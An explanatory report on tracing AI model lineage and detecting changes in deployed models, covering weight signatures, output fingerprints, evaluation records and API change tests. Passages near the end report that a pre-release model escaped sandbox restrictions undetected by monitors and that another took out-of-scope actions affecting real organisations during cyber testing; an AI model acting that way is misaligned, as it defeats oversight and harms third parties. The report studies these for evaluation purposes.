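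According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code. It trained the model mostly on shorter texts, then on longer ones, and then briefly on supervised examples. After that, it used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Composer 2 is therefore fine-tuned from Kimi K2.5, in the broad sense of the term.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its base, Kimi K2.5, as eWeek and VentureBeat reported. The Decoder instead wrote that the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining, a different quantity because it excludes reinforcement learning. Composer 2 derives from Kimi K2.5 under either figure, but the amount of later training affects how well earlier test results apply to it. Moonshot's results for Kimi K2.5 can suggest what to test in Composer 2 but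 cannot replace new tests after so much further training.

Cursor kept its promise with the next release, announcing that it had built Composer 2.5 on "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2", meaning Kimi K2.5. This wording suggests that the two models are siblings, rather than parent and child as their version numbers imply. Cursor may still have reused some of Composer 2's intermediate training.

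### Comparing weights

If both models have open weights, an outsider can test a claimed relation directly. File hashes match only for exact copies, so Thakur and Khoury compare the models by a pattern that fine-tuning mostly preserves.

A typical language model is a stack of blocks. Each block takes a list of *d* numbers, *x*, works out a correction and adds it, giving *x* + *F*(*x*). In a simple block, *F* multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*<sub>in</sub>, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, *W*<sub>out</sub>. The test has six steps:

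1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get *M* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>, ignoring the nonlinear function. *M* has *d* rows and *d* columns.
2. Remove the part that trained models have in common. Training tends to push *M* towards a multiple of the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Writing tr(*M*) for the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries, calculate *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*.
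3. Write the entries of *R* as one long list and scale it to length 1. This list, φ, is the block's signature.
4. Compare every block of model A with every block of model B by the cosine similarity of their signatures, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Average the similarity over the *n* pairs: score(A, B) = (1/*n*) Σ φ<sub>A</sub> · φ<sub>B</sub>.
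6. Score A against models of the same shape that other developers trained independently. Call B related to A only if it scores higher than all of them.

A small invented example shows why the second step matters. Let *d* be 2, and let model A have an *M* with rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1). Its diagonal adds up to −4, so removing the common part leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1). An unrelated model has rows (−1.5, 1) and (−1, −2.5), which leave (0.5, 1) and (−1, −0.5). The two matrices have a similarity of 0.74 before the subtraction, which would wrongly suggest that the models are related, and exactly 0 after it. A lightly fine-tuned copy of A, with rows (−3.2, 1.1) and (0.1, −1), has a similarity to A of 0.999 after the subtraction. The correction is smaller in real models. On small GPT-2-style models, it cut the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

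Thakur and Khoury report an AUROC of 1.0 on both of their benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. One benchmark had 52 pairs of very small networks, and the other had 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters. Among the language models, the highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004, and the lowest for a descendant was 0.855, after the researchers had deleted 70 per cent of its weights.

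Simply comparing the raw weights also gave an AUROC of 1.0 on both benchmarks, so these perfect results don't show that the new method is better. Its advantage is in detecting copies that somebody has tried to disguise by shuffling the hidden units inside a block, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. If *P* is the shuffling matrix, *W*<sub>in</sub> becomes *PW*<sub>in</sub> and *W*<sub>out</sub> becomes *W*<sub>out</sub>*P*<sup>T</sup>. Their product, *W*<sub>out</sub>*P*<sup>T</sup>*PW*<sub>in</sub>, is still *M* because *P*<sup>T</sup>*P* is the identity. On fine-tuned models from four public families, shuffling left the new score almost exactly the same but removed more than 93 per cent of the signal from the raw comparison.

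The Llama 2 comparison is the most realistic evidence. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995 against the base model, and Vicuna-7B scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored close to zero, all below 0.00005 in absolute value according to the paper's text, though its table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. Even 0.0004 is far below 0.336, so the method classified all ten models correctly.

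With only seven independent models for comparison, however, the formal guarantee is weak, because the method's *p*-value cannot fall below 1/(7 + 1), or 0.125, no matter how wide the gap in scores. A determined developer might also hide a copy. In an attack on the small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score to the threshold with a 1.5 per cent loss in performance, though getting it reliably below the threshold meant a 12 per cent loss. A high score is strong evidence of shared weights, but a low one is less conclusive if somebody had a motive to hide the relation.

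### Which model came first

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model comes first, so it cannot distinguish a parent from a child. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies which is the parent by adding a third model, called a witness, from the same family.

Each model's weights can be treated as a point in space. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0) and two separately fine-tuned children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. To determine which of two models, A and B, is the parent, the test calculates the cosine of the angle between the directions from A to B and from A to the witness. It then does the same from B, using the directions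 to A and to the witness. The model with the lower cosine is the parent.

Real model families matched the expected pattern well. In 176 language models from 16 families, the cosine averaged 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. The test got the direction right 95.3 per cent of the time with one witness and 99.4 per cent when averaging over every available witness.

The errors have a geometric cause. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes from the parent, and let λ be the size of the tested child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The rule works when ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the two children learned similar things, which raises ρ, or if the tested child changed little, which lowers λ. The rule is therefore risky when a lightly retrained update is tested against a heavily retrained witness, which is likely among successive releases of a commercial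 model.

The test also assumes that A and B are parent and child. Given two siblings, it will still label one as the parent. Li and colleagues offer a separate check for siblings, but its balanced accuracy was only 82.4 per cent, averaged over its accuracy on siblings and on parent–child pairs. All these figures rely on family trees from Hugging Face metadata, so errors in the metadata could make the tests look less or more accurate than they are.

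### Tests that need only outputs

Outsiders cannot apply either weight test to a model they can reach only through an API, but several other methods compare models' answers instead. Their results depend heavily on how each model receives its questions, as one older method illustrates. Model Provenance Testing, by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, compares how often two models choose the same next word with how often unrelated models do. When Li and colleagues ran it on their collection, it found 146 of 160 true relations and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs.

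Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *STEMMA*, got a much worse result from the same method. They used a chat template, the standard text that wraps a user's message, for many of the models but plain text for some of the source models. The method's AUROC was 0.556, close to guessing, and rose to 0.988 when they used plain text for every model. An outsider testing a commercial product usually cannot remove the template or the system prompt, so the low figure may be more relevant.

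Zhang and colleagues designed their own test, Stemma, to cope with such differences. They named it after stemmatic analysis, which traces the descent of manuscripts through inherited variants. If two manuscripts share an odd mistake, one was probably copied from the other, or both from the same source. To run the test, a researcher asks the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the answers in four different orders. The researcher keeps the questions where the source model picks the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence, and an unrelated model rarely picks that answer. The best 40 form the fingerprint. The researcher then asks the suspect model these 40 questions, again in four orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source model's.

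In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 10. The test's AUROC over 770 pairs was 0.967. It identified 87.8 per cent of related pairs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of unrelated ones.

A false positive rate of one per cent is still high for someone testing many models. Suppose an outsider compares a product with 100 open models, one of which is its true base. The test has an 88 per cent chance of identifying the true base and will produce 0.99 false matches on average, so any given match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A match is much more persuasive when an independent clue, such as a leaked identifier, had already pointed to that model.

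This approach would suit Composer 2, because the test needs scores only from the source model, and Kimi K2.5 is open. Composer 2 would only have to answer questions. But the models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.5, and a coding product may not answer general multiple-choice questions normally. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered the suspected derivative to evade the test.

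Zeng and colleagues tackled the harder problem of picking a model's direct parent from a list. Their method, BReF, needs the probability that each model assigns to the answers A, B, C and D. It makes 13 small edits to each of 971 questions, such as adding a space or replacing "Choose" with "Select", and measures how the probabilities shift. It then takes the 25 questions on which both models' probabilities shift most and compares the directions of the shifts.

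BReF ranked the documented parent first in all 22 cases, from a list of 19 candidates. The best earlier method, which compares models' internal activations, did so in 15. BReF's score fell to between 18 and 20 when Zeng and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, and to 19 with 100 questions instead of 25. The method always ranks some model first, so it gives a wrong answer whenever the true parent is missing from the list.

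| Test | Access it needs | Changes it survived in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Centred signature (Thakur and Khoury) | Weights of two models with the same depth and width | Fine-tuning, merged adapters, quantization, heavy pruning, shuffled or rescaled units |
| Witness Overlap | Weights of both models and a third relative | Fine-tuning, 8-bit quantization, moderate pruning, merging within a family |
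| Stemma | Next-word scores from the source, text from the suspect | Fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantization, distillation, new system prompts and sampling settings |
| BReF | Probabilities of four answers from both models | Instruction tuning, specialised fine-tuning, quantization |

### Distillation

The weight tests and Stemma can disagree about the same two models without either being wrong, mainly because of distillation. A distilled student can start from its own random weights and learn to reproduce its teacher's answers. Very different weights can produce nearly the same answers, and training rewards only the answers, so it doesn't push the student's weights towards the teacher's. In Thakur and Khoury's language-model experiment, distilled students had an average score of 0.002, no higher than models with no connection to the teacher. Thakur and Khoury count such a pair as unrelated,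 while Zhang and colleagues count it as related because the student inherited some of the teacher's behaviour.

An outsider can combine both kinds of test. A high weight score points to shared ancestry in the narrow sense. A weight score near zero combined with matching mistakes suggests distillation, though training on much of the same data might have a similar effect. Some models are related to others in both ways. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, started from Meta's Llama weights and was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so a family tree needs to record the two relationships separately.

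The difference matters for safety because a student model can acquire its teacher's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic gave this as a reason for Fable 5's classifier against distillation. If a competitor distilled Fable 5, comparing the two models' weights would not reveal it, even if both companies made the weights available.

### Two closed models

Outsiders are in the weakest position when both models are closed, because they have no weights to compare. Stemma needs next-word scores from the source model, and BReF needs answer probabilities from both models, but companies may not provide this data. Outsiders may also be unable to query a model at all. For example, only partners chosen by Anthropic can send requests to Mythos 5.

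Better access to outputs would only partly solve the problem. Stemma treats identical weights, a fine-tuned copy and a distilled student all as related, so a match between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not confirm that they have the same weights. Tests for changes in a single endpoint can show that two services answer differently, but a classifier or system prompt could cause the difference even if the weights are identical. Developers can also sell a "pro" mode that runs the same model for longer, and its better answers may look like those of a new model.

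For closed models, the family tree consists mostly of the developer's statements. An outsider should record each statement's exact wording, date and grade, and save a copy. The line between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be marked "same weights, grade B, untested", and the line from Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 should be marked "fine-tuned, grade B, disclosed after launch". OpenAI never named the parent checkpoint of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, so the entry for that parent should stay blank.

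## Recording an evaluation so that its result can be attributed

A record of model lineage is useful only if people can tell which model each test result belongs to. Usually only the evaluator knows this, and the evidence disappears quickly. A developer can point an alias to a different model the next day, and readers cannot later find out which region or system prompt the evaluator used unless the evaluator recorded it.

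### How often researchers can repeat published work

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published experiments on commercial models. They examined 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Sixty-nine of the articles used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The researchers partly reproduced two of the five and could not reproduce the other three.

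Many of the 85 articles left out information that a second team would need.

| Detail | Articles that gave it, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 77 |
| Prompts or prompt templates | 50 |
| Code and data without gaps too large to repair | 35 |
| Temperature | 29 |
| How the researchers handled limits on input length | 22 |
| Other sampling settings (top-p and top-k) | 14 |

In 10 of the 18 studies that looked complete, the model's name was too vague because the code did not specify a dated version.

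A failed replication is hard to interpret when the original study doesn't identify the exact model version. One study reported that GPT-4 succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time when translating programs from Python into other languages. It did not specify which GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues used gpt-4-0613. Over 15 runs, their 95 per cent interval for the success rate was 45.6 to 55.3 per cent. The original researchers may have made a mistake or used a better snapshot. Angermeir and colleagues also had to build their own environment for running the translated programs, which may have affected the result.

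Another of the five studies tested how well models write regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and Angermeir and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They found that 21 of the 26 reported values fell outside their intervals. This is weak evidence against the original study because they tested a different snapshot.

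The failure to fully reproduce any of the five studies is therefore better evidence of poor records than of wrong findings. Vague model names were only part of the problem, since missing files stopped more replications than retired models did. The sample also covers just one field, and the replications used only OpenAI's models. Even so, about two-thirds of the values in a study of detecting security flaws were reproducible, although the researchers had not specified a model version. However, one measure in that study ranged from 50 to 82 per cent over 30 runs of the same setup, so a single run could have given almost any figure in between.

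### What to record

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report, in the paper itself, the exact name and version of the model, the date of the study and every setting they chose that affects the output. They must also publish their prompts, unless confidentiality prevents it. The guidelines recommend reporting default settings too, because a company can change them.

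These are sensible minimum requirements, but an evaluator who may later have to defend a result needs to save more, including the model name returned with each answer, the region and the account type.

| Field | What to save | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Requested identifier | The exact string sent | Readers can look up whether it is fixed or moving |
| Returned identifier | The model name that came back with each reply | It can reveal a redirect |
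| Date and time | When each request started and ended, in UTC | Readers can match replies to updates |
| Host and region | The company, web address and region | Hosts can run one model with different filters and software |
| Account | Its tier, settings and any special access | Companies can give customers different configurations |
| System prompt | The full text, or "unknown" | It affects every reply |
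| Tools | Search, code execution, files and internet access | They change what the model can do |
| Safeguards | Which filters and classifiers were on | They can block or replace answers |
| Reasoning effort | The setting and any limit on length | More reasoning can raise a score without any change to the weights |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p and seed, including defaults | They affect how much answers vary |
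| Raw outputs | Every reply, refusal and error, with its metadata | Other people can grade them again |
| Substitution notices | Any sign that another model answered | The reply may not belong to the model under test, as when Fable 5 falls back to Opus |
| Test materials | Prompts, grading code and number of runs | A second team can repeat the same test |

For every reply, the evaluator should save the time and the model identifier returned with it, not just record them once for the whole study. A test that takes a week can start before an update and finish after it. With a time on each reply, the evaluator can split the results at the update instead of averaging the results of two systems.

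The account used for an evaluation matters because companies often release an update to some users before others. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the configuration that handles a request can depend on region, account tier and the route the request takes. The record should also include any special access. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, stated that Anthropic had given it API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A customer who cannot see the reasoning could not repeat every part of such a test.

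A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows why safeguards and tools need their own fields in an evaluation record. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that internet access was deliberately enabled and that the cyber safeguards used for general-release models were off. A reader who didn't know both facts might expect Fable 5, which has the same weights, to behave the same way for ordinary customers.

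Evaluators need to record prompts exactly, including spacing and punctuation, because Baltes and colleagues cite research in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They also warn that setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Small rounding differences between processors can change one word, and every later word depends on it. Evaluators therefore need to run a test several times and save each result.

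Raw outputs are the most valuable field because nobody can recreate them once the model is no longer available. They might have explained why the eight runs on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in June 2026 all scored exactly zero. Empty or cut-off replies would have pointed to a software fault, and normal replies with different content to a change in the model.

Baltes and colleagues also recommend reporting OpenAI's system_fingerprint code where available, though they note that nobody can use it to go back to an earlier configuration. The code is easy to save, but it changes too often to identify a model.

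Evaluators should write "unknown" for anything they cannot find out, so that readers don't mistake a gap for a default. Software can fill in many of the other fields. For example, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, saves the requested model, settings, messages and returned model name in one log. The evaluator still has to add facts that the software cannot record, such as a private agreement to turn off safeguards. Baltes and colleagues provide a checklist for authors and reviewers, modelled on the one medical researchers use for clinical trials.

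### A worked example

Everything in this record is invented, including the company, Heron Labs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested identifier | heron-latest |
| Returned identifier | heron-3-0814 on all 300 replies |
| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 09:10 to 10:05 UTC; a time saved for each request |
| Host and region | Heron Labs' own API, European Union |
| Account | Standard paid tier, no special access |
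| System prompt | None sent; unknown whether Heron Labs adds one |
| Tools | None |
| Safeguards | Standard; details unknown |
| Reasoning effort | Medium, the default |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 and top-p 1, both defaults; no seed |
| Raw outputs | All 300 replies saved with metadata |
| Substitution notices | None |
| Test materials | 300 requests for help with dangerous chemistry, sent once each; grading code saved |
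| Result | 240 refusals, or 80 per cent |

On 20 November a second researcher sends the same 300 requests to heron-latest and counts only 165 refusals, or 55 per cent. The researcher also runs their own grading code on the saved replies from September and counts 238 refusals, nearly the same as the first team's count, so a difference in grading cannot explain the gap.

The researcher then compares the two records. The region, account, reasoning effort and sampling settings match, but the identifier returned in November is heron-3-1102. Heron Labs still offers the August snapshot, so the researcher sends the 300 requests to heron-3-0814 and gets 243 refusals, or 81 per cent. The original finding was correct for the August snapshot, and the November snapshot refuses far less often.

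If Heron Labs had retired heron-3-0814, the researcher could still have ruled out grading as the cause of the difference and shown that the two results came from different named versions, but could not have confirmed the original figure. If the returned identifiers had matched, the researcher would have needed to check for a silent update.

### When the tested checkpoint is not the released one

A complete record identifies the system that the evaluator tested, but customers may get a different one. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz soon argued, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the card's results did not describe the released model.

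The version of the card that OpenAI posted later that month named two checkpoints. OpenAI had run some safety tests on the released checkpoint, but it had used a "near-final" one for outside red-teaming and for the dangerous-capability tests under its safety framework. OpenAI wrote that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and that the earlier results still applied. Mowshowitz was right about an important part of the card. OpenAI may have been right that the difference was harmless, but outsiders could not check this because they could not test the near-final checkpoint.

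The gap was easier to see with o3, its successor. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The non-profit ARC Prize tested the preview on its ARC-AGI visual puzzles, where it scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. The released model scored 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The tests also used different amounts of computing power, so the scores do not show how much of the drop came from the change of model.

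Public leaderboards have had the same problem. LMArena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena score for one version, Maverick. But *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that Meta had entered an "experimental chat" variant that was not identical to the public release. People who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking therefore got a different model from the one that was ranked. LMArena changed its policies after criticism.

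*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined how companies tested several private variants on LMArena and published only the scores they liked. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4. The researchers also entered identical checkpoints as if they were different models. Choosing the better result raised the score even between identical checkpoints, and choosing between different checkpoints raised it further.

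Every leaderboard score includes some luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring copy will score about 20 points too high on average. Readers couldn't detect this from a record of the winning entry alone, so they also need to know how many variants the company tried.

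### Pre-release tests in 2026

Outside evaluators still test unreleased checkpoints, often to find dangers before the public gets the model. AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 show how much can change under one name. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested what it called a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint". Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that this checkpoint completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

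Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the success rate on the first simulation rose. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But because AISI identified the second model as a newer checkpoint, readers know not to pool the 20 attempts.

METR (2026) published a summary of its Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced the model's release in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but its observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR explained that it had tested a "snapshot", its word for an unreleased checkpoint, and that its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) called the same checkpoint "Model 3 Early". Without that explanation, readers could easily count one checkpoint as two models.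 The word "Early" suggests that a later version existed, but the summary's conclusions refer simply to "Claude Mythos 5.2".

AISI also tested Mythos 5.2 before release, in its work on whether automated monitors can catch an AI agent misbehaving. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) attributes its findings to pre-deployment testing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. In the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that the model carried out got past the restrictions without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

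The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of all the model's runs in which it refused to try. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). Neither figure estimates what Mythos 5.2 would do for a customer with safeguards on.

The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes pre-deployment tests of frontier models but not how the tested versions differ from those that developers later released. Unless AISI or Anthropic confirms that the weights stayed the same, the most accurate label for the result is "pre-release Mythos 5.2, safeguards off". Another model in the study scored 32 per cent on the same measure, but outsiders can say even less about it because AISI calls it only DERWENT and did not disclose who made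 it.

Evaluators also cannot fill a gap in testing with results from a neighbouring version. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had been unable to test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first such omission for an Anthropic model. METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, so its results cannot replace AISI's missing cybersecurity tests.

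Ristea and Mavroudis argue that auditors without a stable reference have two poor choices: repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use of the model as possibly involving an unaudited system. A compromise that takes less work is to plan a second, smaller test before the first one begins. The evaluator asks the developer for the tested checkpoint's internal label and, after release, for a written statement of any changes to the weights, prompts and safeguards. The evaluator then repeats a sample of the original tests through an ordinary customer account. If the results differ, the safeguards may be responsible, so the evaluator should ask for the released model with the same safeguards off before blaming the weights. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should publish the result with the test date and the words "pre-release version".

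## Detecting a change in a deployed model

Even a complete record describes an endpoint only as it was on the day of the test. If a second researcher later gets a different result under the same returned identifier, the best remaining evidence may be the model's answers. Because these vary from run to run, the researcher has to collect many of them and test whether the old and new ones differ by more than chance.

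### The two-sample test

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the endpoint gave answer *y* to prompt *x* when the researcher collected the first sample, known as the baseline. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability now. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the test.

The test produces a *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher raises an alarm when the *p*-value falls below a threshold, α, chosen in advance. This threshold is also the false alarm rate, so with α = 0.05 an unchanged endpoint triggers an alarm in 5 per cent of tests. Power is the probability of an alarm when the endpoint has changed.

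A test's power to detect a change depends on the size of the change and the number of queries. Suppose an endpoint answers "yes" to some question half the time, and an update raises this to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at α = 0.05, a researcher needs about 385 answers from before the update and 385 from after. If the update raises the figure to 90 per cent, about 17 answers from each side are enough. Much of the research is therefore a search for prompts and statistics that turn a small change in a model into a large difference in its answers.

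A test may find no difference because it has too little statistical power, and its result applies only to the kinds of prompt it used. For instance, when OpenAI fixed the image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, a test with text-only prompts would probably have missed the change.

Earlier answers from the same endpoint can serve as the baseline for checking whether it has changed. To check whether another company is serving the model it advertises, the baseline can instead be answers from a trusted copy, such as downloaded weights or the developer's own API.

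### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It works as follows:

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used sets of 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages, each cut off after 100 characters, and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect about 10 continuations per prompt from each source, at temperature 1. Each continuation has at most 50 tokens, the units of text that a model produces one at a time.
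3. Take two continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. This count is the string kernel, *k*(*y*, *y*′). It is the reverse of the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This is the average kernel between pairs of baseline answers, plus the average between pairs of new answers, minus twice the average between a baseline answer and a new one.
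5. Pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with *y* and *y*′ from the baseline and *z* and *z*′ from the new sample:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

In a small invented example that uses letters instead of tokens, the baseline answers are "cat" and "car", and the new answers are "dog" and "dot". Each pair matches in two positions. Across the two samples, only "cat" and "dot" share a letter in the same place, so the average is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − (2 × 0.25) = 3.5. The two other ways of dividing the four words into pairs give −1 and −2.5, so the real division has the largest value. But with only three possible divisions, the *p*-value is 1/3, which is far too high for an alarm. Larger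 samples allow many more divisions and much smaller *p*-values.

Gao and colleagues first ran the test on models they had altered by quantizing them or adding a hidden watermark to their output. With 10 samples per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing full precision from 16-bit precision, a mild form of rounding that many hosts use.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at full and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider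 saw the results before publication.

A failed test does not show whether the host quantized the weights, made a mistake in how it samples answers, or did something else. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

### Audits since 2024

The 2024 count is out of date because it covers old models and hosts have since changed their services. Later audits found more deviations, but none repeated the 2024 survey. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checked five hosted copies of small open models and found clear differences in two, the copies of Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita.

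More serious cases involve unofficial resellers, also called shadow APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that sold "GPT-5" at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another service charged 9 per cent more than the official rate for GPT-4o mini, but its answers looked like those of a Qwen2.5 model. These matches come from comparing the services' answers with those of known models, so they are stronger evidence that the services weren't using the advertised models than that they were using the named substitutes.

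The tests have also become cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models consistently pick some options more often than others, even when told to choose at random, and the pattern differs between models. For each of five such questions, the researchers collect 1,000 answers from a trusted endpoint and 50 from the suspect one, then compare the counts with a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the possible answers.

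Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each for every other. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 for a reusable trusted baseline.

Five questions produce five *p*-values, and the result depends on how a researcher combines them. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) based their test on features such as sentiment and vocabulary and used Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the *p*-values and assumes that the tests are independent. Miao and colleagues used the Cauchy combination test, which tolerates dependence between tests and gives more weight to one very small *p*-value. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, Fisher's method produces about 0.036 and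 the Cauchy method about 0.005. The Cauchy method suits a case where a provider has disguised its substitute on most of the questions.

### Border inputs

The tests above use hundreds of answers and are best at detecting fairly large changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that needs fewer answers because it uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly split. The user must also be able to set the temperature to zero or close to it.

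Before producing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, *z*. At temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*).

Suppose "Sun" and "Moon" both score 10 and no other token comes close. Each has a probability of 50 per cent at any temperature. An update then raises the score of "Sun" to 10.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises to 50.2 per cent, a change that would take a very large sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent. If "Sun" had scored 11 from the start, the model would have answered "Sun" every time at low temperature, both before and after the update.

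A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score as the first token of the answer. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for almost any small change to the weights, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit on a border input as the temperature approaches zero, while on other prompts it falls to zero. Exact ties are extremely rare in theory, but near-ties behave like ties because computers round the scores and their calculations vary slightly between runs.

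To find border inputs, the researchers send very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. They then collect 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and three answers to each whenever they check the endpoint. They measure change by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. The distance is 0 if the shares stay the same and 0.5 if an even split between two answers becomes a single answer.

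Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered in controlled ways. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The next best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year, which is the basis for the paper's claim that B3IT costs one thirtieth as much as its closest competitor. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

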